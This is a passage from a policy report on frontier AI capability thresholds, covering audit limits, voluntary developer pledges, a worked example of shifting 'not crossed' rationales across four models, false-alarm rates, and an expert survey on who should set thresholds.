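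The audit checks compliance, so it could catch a developer that ignored its own alert threshold but might miss one that kept finding new reasons to accept an alert. NASA's waivers followed the agency's procedures and would probably have passed such an audit. The audit is also annual, while some companies release models every month or two.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue.

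In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, voluntarily committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside it, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman made the same voluntary pledge for OpenAI that month. Such evaluators could notice before a release that a company had changed its reasoning, which an annual auditor usually could not do. How much they help will depend on whether they can publish their findings and delay a model.

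Later that month, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and three other companies signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a company could abandon it, as Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause.

By December, the Illinois law was still not in force, but outsiders had done some useful work without it, including METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey and the pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring.

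### A fourth model reaches the alert line

Suppose the hypothetical developer with an alert threshold of 50% and a capability threshold of 70% has kept a running record and has now tested a fourth model.

| Model | Score | Points below the threshold | Reason for "not crossed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52% | 18 | The whole margin of error is below 70% |
| Second | 61% | 9 | The model keeps failing at an essential laboratory step |
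| Third | 68% | 2 | The model still fails at that step |
| Fourth | 69% | 1 | Experts find its plans too vague to follow |

Without the record, the release committee would see only a score below the threshold and a reassuring expert opinion. The record shows that the reason has changed twice, so the developer checks whether the two earlier reasons still apply. Neither does, because the margin of error now includes 70% and the fourth model gets the laboratory step right in 7 of 10 attempts.

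The new reason may still be a good one. To find out, the developer asks outside experts to judge 20 plans from the third model and 20 from the fourth, without telling them which model wrote which. It decides beforehand to apply stronger safeguards if the experts find 5 or more of the fourth model's plans usable. They find 2 usable plans from the third model and 9 from the fourth.

The developer can no longer rely on the plans being vague, so it makes a precautionary designation and releases the model with the stronger safeguards. If the experts had found only 2 usable plans from the fourth model as well, the new reason would have held up. The developer would probably not have tested that reason if the committee had seen only the latest results.

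### False alarms and rules on paper

Strict rules will often stop models that are safe. Suppose 5 of every 100 near-threshold models have actually crossed the threshold, and a follow-up test flags 90% of those but also 20% of the others. The test would flag 4.5 dangerous models and 19 safe ones on average, so about four in five alarms would be false. Staff could learn to expect false alarms, and the alarms would then become routine, which the rule was meant to prevent. A developer can reduce this danger by making the first response fairly easy to carry out, such as a repeat test by outsiders, and reserving a halt for results that the first response confirms.

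Safeguards also burden legitimate users. If one biology request in 100,000 comes from an attacker and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it will block about 1,000 legitimate requests for every malicious one it receives. Giving vetted researchers separate access helps, but vetting takes time and may exclude people outside well-known institutions.

A threshold can also be too low for people to take seriously. Debris hit the orbiter on every shuttle flight, so engineers couldn't use violations of NASA's rule against debris strikes to tell which flight was in danger. A developer may therefore need to change a threshold, as Google's framework allows. To keep developers from changing thresholds to suit a particular model, a rule could allow changes only between rounds of testing and require developers to judge the next model under both the old and new definitions. Under such a rule, Anthropic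 would have had to judge Mythos 5 by both wordings of CB-2.

The hardest problem is that people can follow a rule without letting it affect their decisions. Barkett and colleagues warn that new rules are unlikely to be enough on their own, because normalization happens through rule-following, and NASA's reforms after Challenger wore away within 15 years. A developer could test its reviewers by giving them a release case with a known flaw and seeing whether they reject it.

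### Who should draw the line

Most experts don't want developers to set their own thresholds. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 people from government, companies, universities and civil society to rate their agreement with various statements on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
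| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The survey's most strongly supported statement, at 1.56, was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. The concern that conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds scored 1.54. Participants gave less support to using capability thresholds to decide whether to pause development, which scored 0.50 and was among the most divisive ideas. Support rose to 0.83 for cases where a company had crossed a threshold and lacked adequate safeguards.

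People from the private sector were less keen for companies to notify an independent public body after a model crosses a threshold (0.5, compared with 1.33 for everyone else). The survey ran in autumn 2024, before the near-threshold results of the following two years, and included no direct question about whether thresholds were a good tool.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then using that limit to help set capability thresholds. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limit, as regulators already do in other industries. In the UK nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable.

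A limit of this kind would make it harder for a developer to decide, after seeing a model's results, that the risk was acceptable after all. But Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to determine release decisions by themselves. They also warn that a strict limit would give developers a reason to produce artificially low estimates, so a regulator that set one would need someone independent to check the figures.
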